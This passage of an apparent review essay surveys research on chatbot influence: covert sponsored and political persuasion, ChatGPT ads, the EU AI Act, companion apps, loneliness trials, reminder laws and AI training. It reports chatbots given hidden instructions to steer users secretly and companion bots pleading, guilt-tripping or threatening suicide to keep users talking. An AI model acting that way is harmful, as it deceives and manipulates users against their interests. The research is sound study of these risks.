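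Many people overlook less prominent labels. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" notice in the corner did not notice it. Most participants noticed the brand mentions, but many took them for ordinary advice, and some took the advertisers' links for sources. With the stronger of the two models, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, though these differences are imprecise because each group had only about 30 people. People often miss advertising outside chatbots too. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognised native advertising, which imitates the articles around it.

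Users are generally wary of advertising. In interviews reported in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people who thought of a chatbot as a better search engine were suspicious of it in the same way, and wondered whether websites paid to appear among its links. That suspicion would help them with a paid link, but in the bookshop the sponsor influenced the chatbot's choice of adjectives.

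Users object when they learn that a chatbot was promoting products, but the discovery changes their choices only slightly. When Tang and colleagues revealed the ads, participants called them manipulative and intrusive, and some felt tricked. Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, before and after telling them which books were sponsored. About a third kept the book at first, whichever system they had used. After the disclosure, that share fell by about 5 points among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade and by an insignificant 1 point among those who had used the search page. People who had seen the labels all along reacted just as strongly, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that the labels had not made clear.

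Salvi and colleagues interpret the steady rates at which readers kept their books as a sign that the chatbots had truly convinced them. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good on average as the others, and readers had little reason to give them up. Those readers may have lost only impartial advice.

### Advertising in chatbots today

ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, now carries advertising, in a form quite unlike that in these experiments. OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026 and by October offered them in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Adults on the free and cheapest paid plans may see them.

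OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the ads as labelled boxes below the answer. Separate systems select them based on the conversation's topic and, if the user allows it, past chats. Advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the answers, and by default the chat model has no access to the ads on the user's screen. OpenAI excludes political ads and does not place ads next to conversations about health or politics. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without giving figures.

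If the separation holds, Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that such ads influence users far less than recommendations from the chatbot itself. In their experiment, putting sponsored books first made little difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally. However, users cannot easily check that the separation holds, because an answer that favoured an advertiser would look like any other.

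OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", a new product that comes closer to the experiments. These are business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking the business's ad. Users who do so know whom the agent works for. The assistant in Werner and colleagues' work steered participants even though they also knew whom it worked for.

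Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep ads out of Claude. That month, Rumage (2026) reported in *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* that Google showed ads in its AI search tools but had no plans for them in its Gemini chatbot. Google seems to have reconsidered. In December, Horne (2026) reported in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that the company was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The listing described using several messages from a chat to match users with ads.

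The companies have a commercial reason to keep ads visibly apart from answers, because users dislike seeing the two mixed. In a survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% found ads in chatbot answers unacceptable. But companies also have an incentive to leave ads unlabeled. *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out that an ad inside an answer may read smoothly without a label but feel intrusive with one.

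### Eight weeks of covert argument

Shoppers ask for recommendations, so a sponsored assistant can promote its sponsor in every conversation. But a company that wanted to change its users' politics would have to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such a company could achieve.

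The researchers built a chatbot platform with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was told to keep the argument to a sentence or two, make it at most once per conversation, and raise it only where the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

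Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Participants easily recognised the open attempt to persuade them. They rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" than other participants rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. The people who could most easily tell what the chatbot was doing were therefore the ones who changed their minds most. Forceful arguments make an attempt to persuade both more obvious and more effective. Similarly, in the bookshop, the models sold fewer sponsored books when they had to hide the aim.

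The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers chose the policy because it relates to everyday matters like jobs and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it in their chats. The researchers then gave everyone on the platform a daily economic news story and suggested topics to discuss, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

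The scarcity of arguments explains only part of the weak result. Among people whom the argument reached, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068, just a fifth of the shift in the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. The arguments were also brief, with the sentences that named the policy totaling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

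Timing also explains part of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but many people in the covert group had heard the chatbot's last argument days or weeks before they were surveyed. Among those who had given the chatbot a chance to make its case within a day of the final survey, the estimated shift for people it reached was 0.14, although this group was self-selected. In a side experiment on the same platform, a chatbot that spoke favourably of social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The open conversation's effect may have faded too, but the researchers cancelled the follow-up survey that would have measured this.

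People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the platform was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on five-point scales. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues regard this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from trying covert persuasion. The cost looks small, since people trusted the platform as much as the control group did and used it about as often. The average difference of 0.13 points could mean that a few people clearly noticed or that many were faintly suspicious.

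### Why steering works better in a shop

The shopping experiments and the basic income experiment differ in at least four ways, and no study has varied them one at a time.

How often the subject comes up matters. When a person asks a chatbot to recommend a book, the whole conversation is about which one to choose, so the chatbot can compare the options at length and criticize the alternatives, which it cannot do in a passing remark about basic income.

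The shopper also picks a book at once, while the descriptions are fresh, and has usually heard about it only from the chatbot. A voter's opinion has to last until somebody asks for it, and in the meantime she reads the news and talks to other people.

Prior preference is the most natural explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Werner and colleagues chose two similar novels by one author so that few people would strongly prefer either. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people kept an initially correct choice more often in personal matters, where they had some experience to rely on, than in purchases (30% of decisions against 13%). However, Velez and colleagues found that the covert effect did not depend on how strongly people felt about basic income beforehand. One open conversation greatly changed views in the same population, so their opinions were not hard to change. Basic income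 has had little attention from elected officials, and views on abortion or immigration might be firmer.

Finally, a small influence can change a choice between similar options. If two thrillers appeal to a reader equally, one warm sentence about either can decide which she buys without changing her taste in books. A survey of attitudes would barely detect this influence. The shopping figures therefore look more alarming than the change in people's attitudes justifies, but the seller gets the sale either way.

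Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the eight-week experiment with a brand, such as a maker of headphones, in place of a policy. Users bring up purchases themselves, so a chatbot that quietly favoured the brand would not have to wait for an opening or change the subject. If it still had little effect, the artificial setting of the shopping tasks would probably explain much of the large effects found there.

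### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A regulator must show that the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban on systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances also requires significant harm.

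The covert bookseller meets some of these conditions. Its instructions were to persuade users and hide that it was doing so, which is good evidence of purpose. The experiment also showed that it changed decisions, since twice as many people chose a sponsored book as would be expected by chance. But reading one well-liked novel instead of another causes no significant harm. The same chatbot would be much closer to a breach if it sold loans or the doubtful weight-loss medicine from Sabour and colleagues' study.

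A regulator would find the change in decisions harder to prove outside a laboratory. Customers cannot show what they would have bought if the assistant had been honest, and there is no comparison group unless someone creates one. The company's instructions to the model would help, if the regulator could obtain them. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could send the same questions repeatedly and check whether the answers change.

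The preamble to the Act says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Werner and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the Act excludes advertising, because the preamble does not protect ads that break consumer law. EU consumer law already forbids traders to hide that someone has paid for a higher place in search results, and a regulator who applied that rule to a shopping chatbot would not have to prove significant harm. This makes consumer law more promising than the Act for cases such as a chatbot selling somebody the wrong dishwasher.

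## Can a companion chatbot work on the feelings of people who know it is software?

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots as friends or partners, and the conversation itself is the product. The companies mostly earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so they gain when people keep talking. This gives them a commercial reason to make users feel attached, or guilty about leaving, even if those users know they are talking to software.

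### What companion users know

Users of these apps generally know they are talking to software, and some prefer it that way. A Replika user interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found it easier to tell the chatbot things because "she's just a bot" and would not judge. Others find the knowledge painful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant who had confided in a companion felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), which analyzes posts by Character.AI users, describes both similar disappointment and strong attachment.

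Interviews and posts can't show what share of users know their companion is software, and they leave open what else users believe about it. Someone may know that her companion is software and still think it cares about her, as many heavy users in Rainie and Husser's poll did. So there is good evidence that companion users know they are talking to software, but weaker evidence that they deny it has a mind.

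### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the window, which gives the app a clear signal that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and more often in longer conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the part of a user on six popular apps. It held 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then writing that it was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. The figure ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did this.

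About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the chatbot would suffer without her, pressed her to answer a question, hinted at something she would miss, or described physically holding her back. A few carried on as if she hadn't said goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast with Flourish as a sign that what an app is designed to do matters. But the audit cannot show that any company planned these replies. Character.AI advertises characters that its users create, and a language model could have learned clingy farewells from fiction. Flourish does at least show that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

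The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In May 2025, they had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to "Jessie", which the participants knew was an AI companion, and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or used one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read one of these replies, imagined that they used the app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to stop using it.

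| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to leave the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claim that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, must refer to the number of messages, since time rose only about sixfold. After the hint, participants sent 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. The neutral reply was also a weak comparison, because "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer, while someone who reads that Jessie wants "to say one more thing" has to write back to find out what it is.

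Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger was associated with more messages and words but not more time, perhaps because people wrote a quick complaint and left. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. After Jessie pleaded not to be left alone, one participant wrote "You take care of yourself too".

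Another experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed that the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 without raising enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. However, curiosity statistically accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of extra time, while the hint had added 82 seconds in the first experiment. Much of the effect may come from something the ratings did not measure, such as a habit of letting others finish what they are saying.

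A person can be curious about what a program will print next without believing that it has a mind. The politeness is harder to explain, and could come from habit, alief or make-believe. Either way, people responded to Jessie even though they knew it was an AI.

Physical restraint, neediness and pressure to answer raised people's intention to leave the app by 15 to 28 points, but the hint, which held people longest, had no detectable effect on it. People were reacting to an imaginary app, and those who pay for a companion they have known for months may be slower to leave, or more hurt. But the result suggests that customers won't reliably punish companies for using the most effective tactic.

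People could still recognise the manipulation, and rated even the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The HBS AI Institute's summary of the research, *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived an intent to manipulate.

Guilt usually depends on a relationship, so one conversation with a stranger called Jessie is a weak test of it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions while aged 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such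 extreme cases are.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

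On 100-point scales, people who had one of the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than those who had a colder one. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

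Over the month, people enjoyed the warmer versions less but grew sadder at parting from them. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. Of the participants, 23% showed it. About one more person showed it for every 23 given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, or for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics. But the researchers inferred the pattern from trends in ratings, which are not enough to diagnose addiction. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people may feel a little sad at the end of any daily routine.

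The evidence from people's behavior is less clear than the evidence from what they said. At the end of the study, 44% of those who had talked to a chatbot for a month chose to spend time saying goodbye to it, about twice the rate among people who had talked to one only once. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to these groups, and on average those with a warm chatbot were no more likely to say goodbye than those with a cold one.

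Most participants still believed at the end that AI is not really conscious. So a month of conversation can make people somewhat attached without convincing most of them that the chatbot has feelings. Those who used warmer versions did move towards thinking that AI is conscious, by 5 points out of 100 on average, a shift not seen after a single conversation. These averages don't show whether the people who grew attached were the same people whose beliefs changed.

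A smaller trial of Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships among the 155 people who finished. In the trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), people either talked to Replika or played word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. People who saw more human qualities in the chatbot said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their scores on a separate scale of social health did not reflect this.

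*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers conclude that people's bonds with chatbots and robots can be meaningful, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. Kirk and colleagues' results are consistent with that caution, because their warm chatbots did not measurably harm or improve people's emotional or social health.

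### Loneliness

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a series of experiments. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and people who talked to one every day for a week also felt better. A chatbot that was only helpful had a smaller effect. People who know they are talking to software can evidently still find it comforting.

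The comfort doesn't seem to last or build up over time. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

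In the largest trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone. A trial this large can detect very small effects, so the direction of the change is weak evidence of how much it matters to any one person.

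Chatbots may make users lonelier even without an emotional bond. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. About 84% used AI mostly for productivity. Those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely (a standardised effect of 0.10) and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. A user who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague to fix a spreadsheet misses a conversation, whether or not she believes ChatGPT has a mind.

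Studies without random assignment are hard to interpret because lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, neither the assigned type of conversation nor the use of voice made a significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people instead went on to use chatbots more.

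There is good evidence that companion chatbots bring brief relief, but not that they bring lasting benefit. The evidence for lasting harm is mixed, and whether they do harm depends partly on what people would otherwise have done with the time. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that chatbots do not give people a sense of being known, because "there's nothing there". If he is right, people who know a chatbot is software may find it less comforting but still become attached to it.

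### What New York and California require

Both states have responded with reminders. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, applies to users of all ages. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a companion's operator to notify users at the start of any interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice need not be given more than once a day.

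California's SB 243 requires less for adults. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must tell users that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is AI. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires the operator, by default, to remind the minor every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required reminders for all users.

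Kirk and colleagues' participants grew attached in sessions of 5 to 10 minutes, so under New York's rule they would have seen the opening notice but not the one due after three hours. Adults in California who knew they were using a companion app would have seen no notice. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that New York does not define when one interaction ends and another begins, which makes it unclear when the three hours start again.

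### The dispute over reminders

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may fail or do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, their main point is that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway.

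They also think reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't mock them or gossip, and confiding in someone makes people feel closer. A reminder that the chatbot is not human might therefore encourage them to confide more. Kirk and colleagues' results give some support to this explanation of why people confide, since participants felt comfortable sharing personal information even with the colder versions. But the claim that a reminder would make people confide more than they already do is speculative.

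Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's more serious worry is about isolated users, who may feel even more alone when a notice tells them that the companion they see as their only support isn't human. Campos-Castillo warns in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) that this could increase suicidal thoughts in people who already feel they have no one else. She and Laestadius point to a young person who died by suicide after writing about joining a chatbot in its world. This is a good reason to word and time reminders carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder would have made things worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject all reminders, and they want research on when to show them.

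Supporters of the laws also accept that users know a companion is software. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores says that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts this. The state's announcement, published in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, likewise presents the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use". The two sides largely agree about what users believe, but they disagree about the effect of reminding them during a conversation. Bores expects users to step back, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that they will feel worse or confide more.

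No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned companion users to receive these reminders and tracked the results. Such an experiment would need to measure belief, feeling and behaviour separately, because a reminder could change one without changing the others.

If nearly everyone already knows that a companion is software, reminding them can do little to change their beliefs. But Kirk and colleagues' participants moved slightly towards thinking that AI is conscious, and regular reminders might slow that change. New York's notice isn't well designed for this, because "not a human" leaves open whether the chatbot has feelings. Campos-Castillo describes the law as also requiring a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion, but Section 1702 contains no such wording.

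Reminding a user that a companion chatbot is software might make her less attached to it, or leave her just as attached but sadder about the attachment. In the second case, a survey that measured only attachment would wrongly suggest that the reminder had no effect.

Behaviour may be the easiest of the three to change, since an interruption can end a long session even if the user's beliefs and feelings stay the same. California's reminder for minors both interrupts the session and advises a break. If it reduces use, the cause may be the interruption or the advice rather than the statement that the chatbot is not human. A message that only advises a break might work as well, with less risk to lonely users. An experiment could compare the two messages.

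Neither state times its reminders for the moment when a user says goodbye and the chatbot asks her to stay. De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that it might help to tell her then that the app makes money when she keeps talking, but neither state requires its reminders to say this.

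## Do expertise and training in AI protect people?

Most users already know that a chatbot is software, so a reminder teaches them nothing new. Training can teach them much more, such as why language models invent facts and how to check an answer. Knowing the subject and habitually thinking answers through before accepting them might also protect people. A person may have one of these advantages without the others. For example, an experienced radiologist may know nothing about language models.

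### Knowing the subject

People who know a subject well follow fewer wrong suggestions about it, but they still follow many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw a suggested rating next to each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

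| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience more than doubled their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but made almost no difference when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists misrated over half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, though they might have misrated some of these without any suggestion.

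*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found an even stronger effect of training level. The more senior trainees had about a tenth of the junior trainees' odds of automation bias, though with so few people the true difference could be much smaller. More experienced pathologists also relied less on AI in Rosbach and colleagues' study.

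Experts may do better partly because they can check an answer quickly. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. If so, expertise protects people only within their own field, and people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

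Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference materials and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The recommendations offered to half of the physicians contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

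Three assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with flawed recommendations also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

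These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were correct. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct recommendations, the errors lowered its scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to errors. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. If untrained physicians would have scored 60% with the same flawed recommendations, the course protected people a good deal, but if they would have scored 73%, as the trained physicians did, it had no effect. The course could even have lowered scores by making physicians more comfortable consulting ChatGPT.

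The study also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the first group got from good advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute all of it to automation bias, but some physicians may simply have missed out on help that would have improved their answers.

Other trials also lack an untrained comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* notes that nobody knew whether AI training improves physicians' reasoning when they have a language model, but all 60 of its participants had received AI training. All 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had also received AI training, but that trial tested nudges rather than training.

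### Comparing trained and untrained people

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, did include an untrained group. They randomly assigned 274 US adults either to watch a video on the history of AI or to spend about 15 minutes on a tutorial in which they acted as a language model in training. Tutorial participants predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, and chose the reply that would earn the higher reward.

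Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second tried to get money from people by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York while promoting "featured" hotels.

The tutorial reduced the chatbot's odds of persuading a participant by 42%, but the confidence interval runs from 4% to 65%. A 42% reduction in odds is a smaller percentage reduction in the share of people persuaded. The chatbot that asked for money without a cause persuaded 32.4% of the people who had watched the video, and 42% lower odds would bring that down to about 22%. Participants knew they would not really pay anything, so they may have been more generous or less careful than with their own money.

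It's unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their AI literacy higher than the others did (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70), but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so trust doesn't explain the tutorial's effect either.

The tutorial may have protected people because it taught them about persuasion as well as about AI. Besides explaining how models are trained, it included examples of manipulation, had participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed them how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's statement of purpose also made people think about persuasion, and it halved their chatbot's effect. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the examples of persuasion from the tutorial and seeing whether the rest still protects people.

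Trained participants were also less likely to donate to the charity, so the tutorial may make people resist good causes as well as bad ones. They rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible, which Fan and colleagues interpret as some sign of discernment. But the researchers found that this chatbot's most common tactics were biased information and appeals to scarcity, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that people had learned to recognize its manipulation.

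In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried to teach habits as well as facts. In a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a useful answer, evaluating the answer, and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

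Pupils who attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts without changing them, compared with 66.7% for pupils who did not attend. When workshop pupils used one unchanged, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and did slightly better on the problems.

These results are promising because they measure what pupils did rather than what they said about themselves. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by school timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The test came only two days after the workshop and covered incomplete answers, so it is weak evidence of how well pupils would resist a chatbot designed to persuade them.

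Training can also backfire. In 2023, researchers reported an experiment with more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also received a short training in how to use it, mainly in writing prompts. The training may have made people more confident in the results without making them better at spotting errors.

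### Politically biased chatbots

On a political question, a chatbot can influence people without making an error they could catch. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions attached to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted in Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*).

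In one task, participants gave their opinion on obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. The topics included covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. In about 81% of the opening questions, participants only asked what the topic was. In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, then revised the budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

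The biased chatbots shifted people's choices even when the bias ran against their party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education spending by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education spending by 5.0 points and cut public safety spending by 6.6. Participants exchanged only about five messages with the chatbot on average.

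Fisher and colleagues report that knowing more about AI slightly reduced the influence, and they therefore recommend AI education. The evidence is thin. They measured knowledge by asking participants whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. The only clearly significant result was that, on topics conservatives tend to support, Democrats who thought they knew more than most people shifted further in the liberal direction than other Democrats did.

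That result may not show resistance. Fisher and colleagues added knowledge as a control variable, which compares the two groups' average shifts across all three chatbots. A Democrat who moves in the liberal direction has resisted the bias if she was talking to the conservative chatbot, but has gone along with it if she was talking to the liberal one. Two results on the budget came close to significance, but the researchers made about a dozen such comparisons, and one or two would be expected to come that close by chance.

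Recognising the bias did not help either. Of the people given a biased chatbot, 54% said after the tasks that it was probably or definitely biased, but their choices had shifted about as much as the rest of the group's. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and some people may have recognised the bias only when the researchers asked about it at the end.

The transcripts suggest why knowledge of AI might not help much here. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one talked more about fairness and vulnerable residents. As with the sponsored dishwasher, understanding language models doesn't tell users what a chatbot's hidden instructions are, so knowing about city budgets would probably help them more.

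### Overestimating one's own knowledge

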